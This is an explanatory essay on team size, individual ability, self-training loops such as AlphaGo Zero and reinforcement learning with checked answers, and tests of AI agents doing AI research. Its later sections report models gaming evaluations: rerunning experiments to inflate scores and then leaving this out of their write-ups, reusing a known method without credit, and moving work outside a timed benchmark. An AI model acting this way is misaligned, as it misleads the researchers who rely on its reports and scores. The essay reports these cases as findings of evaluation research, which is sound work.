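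His example is a job that should take three programmers four months, or 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two person-months get done. That leaves seven for a team of five with one month to go. Dividing the work again and testing it also take extra time. If that adds three person-months, the team of five finishes after five months, when the original three would have finished by themselves. If it adds more, hiring the new people has delayed the project.

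Training costs grow in proportion to the number of new people, but coordination can cost more. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has

n(n − 1)/2

pairs to keep in touch. That is 3 pairs for three people, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. A hundred people have about 33 times as many person-hours as three people, but 1,650 times as many pairs.

Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. It applies when the project is already under way, newcomers need training from people who would otherwise be working, and the parts of the job depend on each other. It doesn't apply to picking cotton, for example, because people can divide up the field and work separately. A manager can avoid most of the n(n − 1)/2 links between n people by dividing the project into parts with clear boundaries, so that most people need to talk only to their own group.

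Studies of open-source software disagree about how output per person changes with team size. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tried to explain why studies with similar methods reached different results, some finding that output grew in proportion to team size or faster. In their own data, output per person fell as teams grew, according to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025). *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study in which larger teams produced more per person, but the effect weakened above ten members. It also cites evidence that projects are more productive when a few developers do most of the work and incorporate occasional contributions from others.

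A fall in output per person is a weaker effect than the one Brooks's law describes. If doubling a team lowers each member's output by 20%, the team still produces 60% more. Popular projects also attract many people who fix one small thing and leave, which lowers the average even if they don't slow anyone else down.

### Large teams, small teams and new ideas

Extra people might still change the kind of work a team does. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They used a *disruption index*, which depends on whether later papers that cite a paper also cite the earlier work it built on:

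D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. If these numbers are 6, 2 and 2, the index is 0.4. It is 1 when all these later papers cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 when they all cite both.

The disruption index fell as teams grew. In a 2017 version of the study, Wu and colleagues found that solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Nearly two thirds of the overall effect remained when they compared papers by the same author and controlled for subject. They suggest that large teams avoid risky ideas because they need regular successes to keep their funding. James Evans told UChicago News, in *Bigger teams aren’t always better in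 science and tech*, that funders should back many small, mostly separate efforts.

But a paper can be important without being disruptive. Wu and colleagues' examples of papers with low disruption include one reporting the experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted decades earlier. The experiment won a share of the 2001 Nobel Prize.

The index also tends to give lower scores to papers with longer reference lists, because a later paper that cites one of them is more likely to cite one of its references as well. Large teams cite more references, so their papers would score lower even if they were equally original. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) found that the link between team size and disruption is very small, and turns positive at eight authors or more. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative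 Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that critics had counted only five years of citations, while small teams' papers often take longer to be noticed. When they counted ten years or more, the negative link returned, even after they adjusted for the length of the reference list.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size instead of falling, at every citation window from two to 30 years. This method may overcorrect. A later paper that cites both a team's paper and a deleted reference can look as if it ignored the earlier work, which makes the team's paper seem more disruptive, and larger teams lose more references.

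Huang and Xie also devised a measure that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores. The mean score rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and the measure identifies prizewinning papers much better than the old index does. But a paper cited far more often than its references will usually score well, and prizewinning papers tend to have many citations, so this result doesn't show that the measure separates originality from fame.

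Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades. This is strong evidence that large teams can produce breakthroughs, but it doesn't show that adding authors causes them. A promising project may attract more people, or it may need expensive equipment that takes a team to run.

None of these studies compares equal amounts of work. In Wu and colleagues' data, teams of ten were about 50% more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper. If every author spent the same time on a paper, ten people writing one paper each would produce almost seven times as many highly cited papers as ten people writing one together. People on large teams often work on several papers at once, so the real difference is probably smaller.

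### How much one able researcher is worth

In mathematics, researchers can compare people's ability before their careers begin. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed 4,710 teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The contest has six problems worth 42 points in total. Among people from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations later in life, so ten extra points were associated with roughly 30% more publications and 50% more citations. Points on the hardest problems best predicted later success.

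The differences were much larger for exceptional achievements. Gold medallists who went on to a PhD in mathematics were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the top ten PhD programmes. This ratio is imprecise because only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won a Fields Medal. It also compares individuals' chances of winning, so it doesn't show that 50 of those graduates working together would equal one gold medallist.

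Opportunity also matters. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34% less than contestants from high-income countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. Olympiad success may itself help contestants get into better universities and find better supervisors. Agarwal and Gaule leave open whether a high score reflects innate ability or practice, but either counts as better cognition.

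Scientific output is also very uneven. In 1926, Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n², so for every hundred authors with one paper there is about one with ten. In Wu and colleagues' sample of 88,863 scholars, one had contributed to 924 articles, while more than 10,000 had contributed to only one.

In 1957 the physicist William Shockley suggested how modest differences in ability could produce such a wide spread in output. A successful paper requires several things, such as finding a good problem, working on it effectively and knowing when to stop. If there are eight of these and one researcher is 50% better at each, that researcher produces about 26 times as much (1.5^8). The same multiplication is why problems with many steps can take so many repeated attempts to solve.

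A very uneven distribution can also arise among people of equal ability. One cause is that well-known scientists get more credit, money and students, which help them produce more. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect. If each author's chance of writing the next paper is proportional to the number they already have, a few authors end up with most of the papers. *Publish or Perish* (2023) found, in 5.6 million biomedical articles, that abler authors have longer publishing careers, so a lifetime total also partly reflects who stayed in research. The Olympiad results are better evidence for the value of ability because contestants were scored before their careers began.

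### When several people make the same discovery

Different people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that such discoveries don't depend on one exceptional mind. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922. They argued that once the necessary earlier work exists, somebody will make the discovery.

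The list leaves out discoveries that only one person made, so we can't use it to estimate how common these are. The people on it were also rarely average. Because Leibniz also developed calculus, we know the world didn't need Newton for it, but we don't know that a large number of ordinary mathematicians would have been enough.

Merton used multiple discoveries, those made independently by more than one scientist, to compare one great scientist with many others. He found at least 32 in the papers of the physicist Lord Kelvin. About 30 other scientists, some as eminent as Hermann von Helmholtz, had between them made the same discoveries. For that set of discoveries, Kelvin did the work of about 30 people. That number overstates how many of them it would take to replace him, because they also made many other discoveries.

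Multiple discoveries are also a sign of crowding. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples at random. Many reach for the same apple as someone else, so on average they pick only 632 different ones. A second thousand people reaching for the same thousand apples would add only 233 to that total.

| People reaching at random | Different apples they pick, out of 1,000 |
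|---|---|
| 100 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 632 |
| 2,000 | 865 |
| 5,000 | 993 |

### Proofs and experiments too large for one person

Some projects take more work than one person could do in a lifetime. The standard example in mathematics is the classification of finite simple groups. A finite group can describe the symmetries of an object, and the finite simple groups are the basic components of all the others. According to the theorem, each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred authors, and most of the articles were published between the 1950s and the 1980s.

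The classification of finite simple groups suited collaboration among many mathematicians because the proof could be divided into cases. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein laid out a programme for completing it, and different mathematicians took on different parts. But some parts needed exceptional people. Walter Feit and John Thompson's 1963 paper on groups with an odd number of elements was 255 pages long, and its methods made much of the later work possible.

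Someone who wrote a hundred pages of such proofs every year would need a century for the whole classification. A sufficiently able mathematician who thought a hundred times faster might finish in a year, so the obstacle for one person is more the length of a human life than the limits of what one mind can understand. So much work is also hard to check. Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one case had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with more than a thousand further pages.

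Experimental science can need even more people. In 2015, two teams at the CERN laboratory published a paper with more than 5,000 authors on the mass of the Higgs boson. Many of them had built or operated the detectors, so the number reflects the size of the equipment more than how many people could usefully think about one problem.

### What carries over to copies of an AI model

Copies of an AI model avoid several problems of a growing organization. In *Notes and References*, Brooks quotes an estimate that a large project can sustain staff growth of 30% a year. At that rate, growing tenfold takes almost nine years. OpenAI went from about a hundred agents on the Euler equations to about 10,000 on Navier–Stokes within days. Trammell points out that new copies can start with everything the others know, without years of education, and can share code and experiment records. They also won't leave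 to found a competitor, as human researchers sometimes do.

So the work of training people in Brooks's example nearly disappears, but the work of coordinating them doesn't. A team of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages about the problem, so even if each message had been between a different pair, about 95% of the pairs would never have exchanged one.

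Unlike a human organization, which can't hire a thousand people as good as its best researcher, a company can run a thousand copies of its best model. The fall in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu describe therefore doesn't apply to the copies. They also needn't be under pressure to protect a reputation or keep a grant, which may make large human teams cautious.

The greatest disadvantage of using copies is less variety. Trammell writes that even if every copy were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. In Price's example, a thousand copies that all prefer the same hundred apples would pick at most a hundred. A coordinator could solve this by assigning each copy a different apple to pick, as long as it knows where the apples are. But it can't assign a research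 approach that neither it nor any copy has thought of.

Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones by training copies differently or letting them learn from different experiences. That would take extra work on each copy and might make some copies better or worse researchers.

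## Training a model on the results of its own search

Copies of a model can share a discovery by message, but this doesn't make any copy more capable. Developers can also train the model on the best results of its own search, so that it gives the better answer straight away. The improved model can then search again and find even better answers. Training can therefore turn more cognition into better cognition.

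### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

AlphaGo Zero started with a network whose parameters were random. Silver and colleagues describe the loop that improved it:

1. **Search.** The program plays against itself, searching before each move.
2. **Record.** It stores how often the search visited each move and, once the game is over, who won.
3. **Train.** The network learns to predict the search's choices and the winner.
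4. **Repeat.** The new network guides the search in the next games.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search looks at the replies and spends 800 of its 1,600 visits on that move. Training then pushes the network's probability toward 50%. The next search starts with a better estimate of which moves matter, so it can use its visits to look further ahead.

Formally, training minimizes

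(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of it, π(a) is the search's probability for move a, and p(a) is the network's. The last term keeps the parameters θ small, so that the network is less likely to memorize individual games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) applies the same idea to Hex and calls it *expert iteration*. The slow tree search is the expert, and the fast network is the apprentice that learns to imitate it.

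The loop can correct the network's errors because the search follows the rules exactly and every game has a definite winner. Silver and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the moves of strong human players. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training.

The program played 4.9 million games in three days, searching for about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that adds up to about 12 years of search, done in parallel. The network that nearly matched the 2015 AlphaGo without any search came from a longer run of 40 days.

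### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

Developers of reasoning models use a similar loop on problems with checkable answers, a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model before this training is the *base model*. It makes, say, eight attempts at each problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common version of the method, each attempt then gets a score

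A = (r − average r in the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its score, A, is positive and less likely if A is negative. If two of the eight attempts are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Here the search consists of repeated attempts, with no tree and no lookahead. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out another difference from Go. A text has so many possible continuations that a model with random parameters would almost never produce a right answer, so training has to start from a model already trained on a large amount of text. That earlier training makes right answers possible but also limits which solutions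 the model tries.

### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues asked whether the training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before or just makes it solve the same ones more often. They gave base models and their trained versions the same number of attempts, up to 1,024, at each problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters on 821 olympiad-level problems that it hadn't trained on.

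| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the single-attempt score, while coverage fell by five percentage points. Five other training methods gave similar results. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 at least once, and its base model solved the same 19 and four others.

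Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model more likely to find solutions already within its reach, without adding new ones. *Distillation*, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised coverage as well, so the small models did have room to improve.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

One objection is that a right answer can come from wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as correct only if another model also judged its reasoning correct (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025). By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The advantage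 was less clear on two benchmarks that the base model could already solve in a few tries, and it disappeared on a third benchmark with many physics problems.

Guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. Base models also caught up in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and for 24 of those problems they found at least one answer with sound reasoning.

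Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science and puzzles. They called the method ProRL and argued that it let the model solve problems that its base model couldn't. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), written partly by people who had worked on ProRL, tested this claim with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the base model never did, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Chance alone would produce some gains and some losses, but in roughly equal numbers, so the net loss appears to be real.

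The gain in reliability was often large. On difficult graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised the success rate of a single attempt from 12% to 96%, although the models from before and after training both solved every puzzle at least once in 2,048 attempts. On three other types of puzzle, the first ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested.

### How new abilities can be hidden

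A model can learn to solve new problems even as its total coverage falls, if it loses more problems than it gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved.

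They blame the losses on too much training on problems the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success, so further training on that problem can't improve coverage. But it makes the model produce a few solutions more often and others less often. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, the average one-attempt score on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

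Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. They used a version of the method that penalizes wrong attempts even when there is no right one to compare them with. On the harder benchmarks, coverage rose above the base model's. This is good evidence that training can enable a model to solve new problems and that this is hard to see with the usual training method, though the experiments covered only models of about 7 billion parameters.

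*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a study of 20 released models, found mostly the simpler kinds of improvement. Trained models finished within the token limit more often and were right more often when they finished, but they rarely solved a problem that the base model had failed eight times. The study also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. It took a random sample of the new steps in those solutions, and nine out of ten of the sampled steps that a human confirmed also appeared somewhere in the base model's attempts.

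In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested small models that could reliably do every step of a task. Some still failed to learn the whole task because none of their attempts during training contained a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples was enough for these models to start learning it.

Studies of what happens inside the models also reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 reasoning-related internal features that were close to zero early in training and clearly active by the end. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right.

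In the clearest case of a new ability, a model learned to solve puzzles that no model could have seen before. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at every test puzzle in one family, and training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and later switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 more steps, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family.

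### What keeps the loop going

The loop needs some successes to learn from. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, only about one group of eight attempts in 131,000 contains a complete solution, so there is almost never anything to reinforce. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that several more elaborate training methods, including partial rewards, failed on a graph-search task the model had never solved, but adding easy examples worked. Partial rewards helped in Sun and colleagues' experiment, possibly because passing more tests led the model toward a complete program.

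Problems also have to get harder as the model improves. In Chen and colleagues' run, the share of training problems on which at least seven of eight attempts succeeded grew from 16% to 64%, leaving less to learn. AlphaGo Zero avoids this because its opponent is always as strong as it is. For other tasks, someone has to supply the harder problems. If practice on short problems raises the chance of getting each step right from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance that at least one of eight attempts at a ten-step problem succeeds rises from under 1% to about 20%, and the model can begin to learn from those problems too.

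In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) built such a sequence in three rounds. In each round, they measured which problems the model could solve in 256 attempts, gave it a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and then trained it on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this raised average coverage with 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. Part of the gain may come from the stronger model's ideas rather than the models' own search.

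The attempts must also stay varied enough to include rare solutions. ProRL used 16 attempts per problem, and its model stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point with 512 attempts per problem, and the model began to improve again. If a solution has a one-in-500 chance of appearing in each attempt, 16 attempts will include it about 3% of the time and 512 attempts about 64% of the time. Some of a model's apparent limits therefore come from how much its developers let it search during training.

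Finally, the checker has to be sound. A search that exploits a flaw in the checker produces one bad result, but training on that result makes the model likely to exploit the flaw again. Replacing the checker with a majority vote would be risky for a similar reason, because when the model's most common answer is wrong, training would make it even more common. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that as the reward becomes less independent of the model, measured gains depend more on exploitable patterns in the evaluator.

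### When training pays for itself

Training uses a lot of compute once, while repeated attempts use a little on every question. Chen and colleagues' standard run made eight attempts at each of about 7,500 problems in each of 20 passes, or about 1.2 million attempts in total. On three of their four benchmarks, the base model with two attempts and a checker scored about as well as the best conventionally trained version with one attempt. Training therefore saved about one attempt per question, so the model would have to answer over a million questions before the attempts saved matched those used in training, even without counting the compute for updating the model. Training helps more when the user has no checker, because a second attempt is then of little use.

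The calculation is very different for Sun and colleagues' puzzles. The base model failed 12,800 times in a row, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. The 450 training steps before the breakthrough took about 350,000 attempts, plus the warm-up with partial credit. Training the model first would therefore take fewer attempts in total for anyone who wanted to solve more than about a hundred such puzzles.

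In related tests with simulations of bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and some new combinations of familiar tasks, but did badly when a problem needed an unconventional approach. A new kind of problem may therefore require its own training. A laboratory working on a single open problem doesn't have hundreds of similar ones to train a model on, but it can use easier problems with checkable answers and then try the open problem again. Spending computation on this training could produce a model that solves the open problem, even if spending the same amount on more attempts by the current model never would.

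## Tests of AI systems doing AI research

AI companies want their models to invent better ways to train models. This is a harder test than proving theorems. A computer can check a formal proof without running any experiments, but testing a new training method requires training runs that take hours or days on expensive processors. Small experiments can also mislead, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

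Suppose a new method raises a model's test score by one point on average, while the scores of identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. With one run of each method, the new one looks worse than the old 24% of the time. With ten runs of each, it looks worse only about 1% of the time. But if each run takes 20 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), ten runs take 200, and testing a thousand ideas with ten runs each takes 200,000. Trying many ideas and keeping the best works well when each test takes little compute, but here it soon requires too much.

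### Rediscovering a method that people had found

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as a recent human invention it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to improve on a strong existing method by coming up with ideas, programming them and running the experiments.

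| Model | Did it know SDPO? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably, from its training data | The highest score, but below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably, from its training data | Below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5 with the paper's text | Yes | Below SDPO's |

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. The share is 15% if we compare scores after similar training time and leave out changes outside the task. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

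When the models struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If a method's score has a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of ten runs is on average 1.5 points above its mean, and the best of a hundred is 2.5 points above. The extra runs therefore improved the reported results without improving the method. Averaging them would have made the comparison more reliable, as in the example above.

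Both models recognized in their transcripts that the reruns would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Both write-ups also gave long descriptions of mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully, which limits the value of running many copies. If each report takes a day to check, checking one report from each of a thousand agents would be about four years of work for one researcher.

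GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch AI had built the test, and both showed signs of having memorized details of the SDPO paper. Astra based its method on a partial reimplementation of SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments failed. Fable 5 didn't match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. In Hasan and colleagues' olympiad experiments, a 25-word sketch was enough for GPT-5.5 to complete almost every proof. Here the full paper was not enough, so the models had trouble carrying out the right idea as well as finding it.

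Owen and Bye give results for only one budget, so we can't tell how much a larger one would have helped. The models had already started repeating runs, so more GPU time would probably have helped little unless they used it differently.

### Two unpublished research questions

Unlike SDPO, many research questions don't come with a score to beat, so someone has to judge whether the answer is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

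One question was whether changing a language model's parameters can adjust separate personality traits. The other was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off for changes in the incoming data that make the predictions less accurate, but not for harmless changes.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional GPU credits, and full web access, and could pass work to helper agents. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections.

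The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote complete papers, with people stepping in mainly to fix a bug in the software that ran them, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Of 11 collaborators who had made predictions beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues identify five reasons why the agents failed anyway:

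1. They misjudged what makes a publishable result. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and the alarm agent went from a few failed attempts to the claim that no method of that kind could work.
2. They didn't respond creatively to criticism. When reviews found a basic flaw, they added caveats and narrowed their claims.
3. They didn't start again when an approach failed. The alarm agent rejected all six of its approaches within the first 14 hours and never fundamentally changed direction in the days that remained.
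4. They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.
5. They lost track of instructions. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

The agents had their own reviewer, a separate AI agent that saw only the finished paper. Across about 15 rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems the authors later raised. If such a reviewer were reliable, developers could use it to choose among many attempts or to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

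To check whether the model or its software caused the first agent's failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, using a setting that coordinates several agents. This run spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, leaving little to test its best candidate on a larger scale. It found more realistic data than the first agent had used, but it made no new contribution either.

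More thinking did help up to a point. In earlier pilot runs without reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or money would have changed the outcome, since the reviewers objected mainly to the papers' reasoning and choice of experiments. But the team didn't test larger budgets, and the original authors had spent months and far more GPU time on their papers.

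The study has only five runs, including the pilots. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this bias. The researchers left out Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have lowered its score in InnovationEval.

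### When the task has a score

Agents do much better when they only have to improve a number. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples. In one, an automated search over ways of training a small language model beat the human baseline for training speed. In another, agents working in parallel found better ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, and did better than humans in a limited comparison. AlphaEvolve's search for better algorithms is a similar case.

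A model can also carry out a routine training job. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol found the settings, chose the processors and trained the smaller model from only a short prompt, though an OpenAI employee later qualified this account.

Ability still matters when attempts can be scored, as a training speedrun shows. The task is to train a network to recognize small images with 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one processor, and the record stood at 1.98 seconds. Three models tried to beat it with up to 100 million tokens per run. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record. Fable 5 cut the time to 1.83 seconds, mainly by starting the training on shrunken images, a trick people had long used on other image tasks. The two older models had also considered this idea, but neither tried it. Opus wrongly believed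 that an existing solution already used it. Further runs would have helped them only if one of those runs had tested the idea.

The timer initially showed a 22% improvement for Fable 5, but only 7.6% was real. The rest came from tricks such as moving part of the work outside the timed period. People therefore had to inspect the winning solution, even for a task as simple as making a program faster.

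In a similar test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The later model may have used more tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from greater ability.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

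METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether a company whose researchers use AI is making faster progress. A small team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

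The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this drop may mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the index did understate the earlier models, the real acceleration would be smaller than the scores suggest.

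METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the contributions add up, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can't check this part of the argument.

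The conclusion also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. That explanation is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

### People with agents and agents alone

These findings can all be true, because METR measured people working with AI and the other two studies tested AI mostly on its own. A researcher who chooses good ideas and notices misleading results can leave programming, experiments and tuning to agents. She can also stop a project that is going nowhere, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study didn't do.

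METR's next study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), points to the same conclusion. It updated METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, where length means the time a person would need, by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker where a task calls for judgement. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

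The most natural reading is that large numbers of agents can contribute to engineering and scored optimization, because the work divides into separate experiments and a test shows which ones succeeded. Choosing a direction and judging a result depend more on ability, and agents with poor judgement mostly add results that someone else has to check.

Some of the data don't fit this reading. Fable 5 failed to match SDPO even when given the paper, so execution was part of the difficulty. The speedrun had a clear score, yet success still depended on the model. The authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable. The agents were weak at deciding what to do after the first experiments failed, which is only one part of research taste.

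The size of the acceleration is a bigger problem for this reading. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra research labour it would take to double the pace of progress. (She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.) Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each contributed half of the old pace and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods contributed two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the speedup, she uses a range of two to three.
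2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

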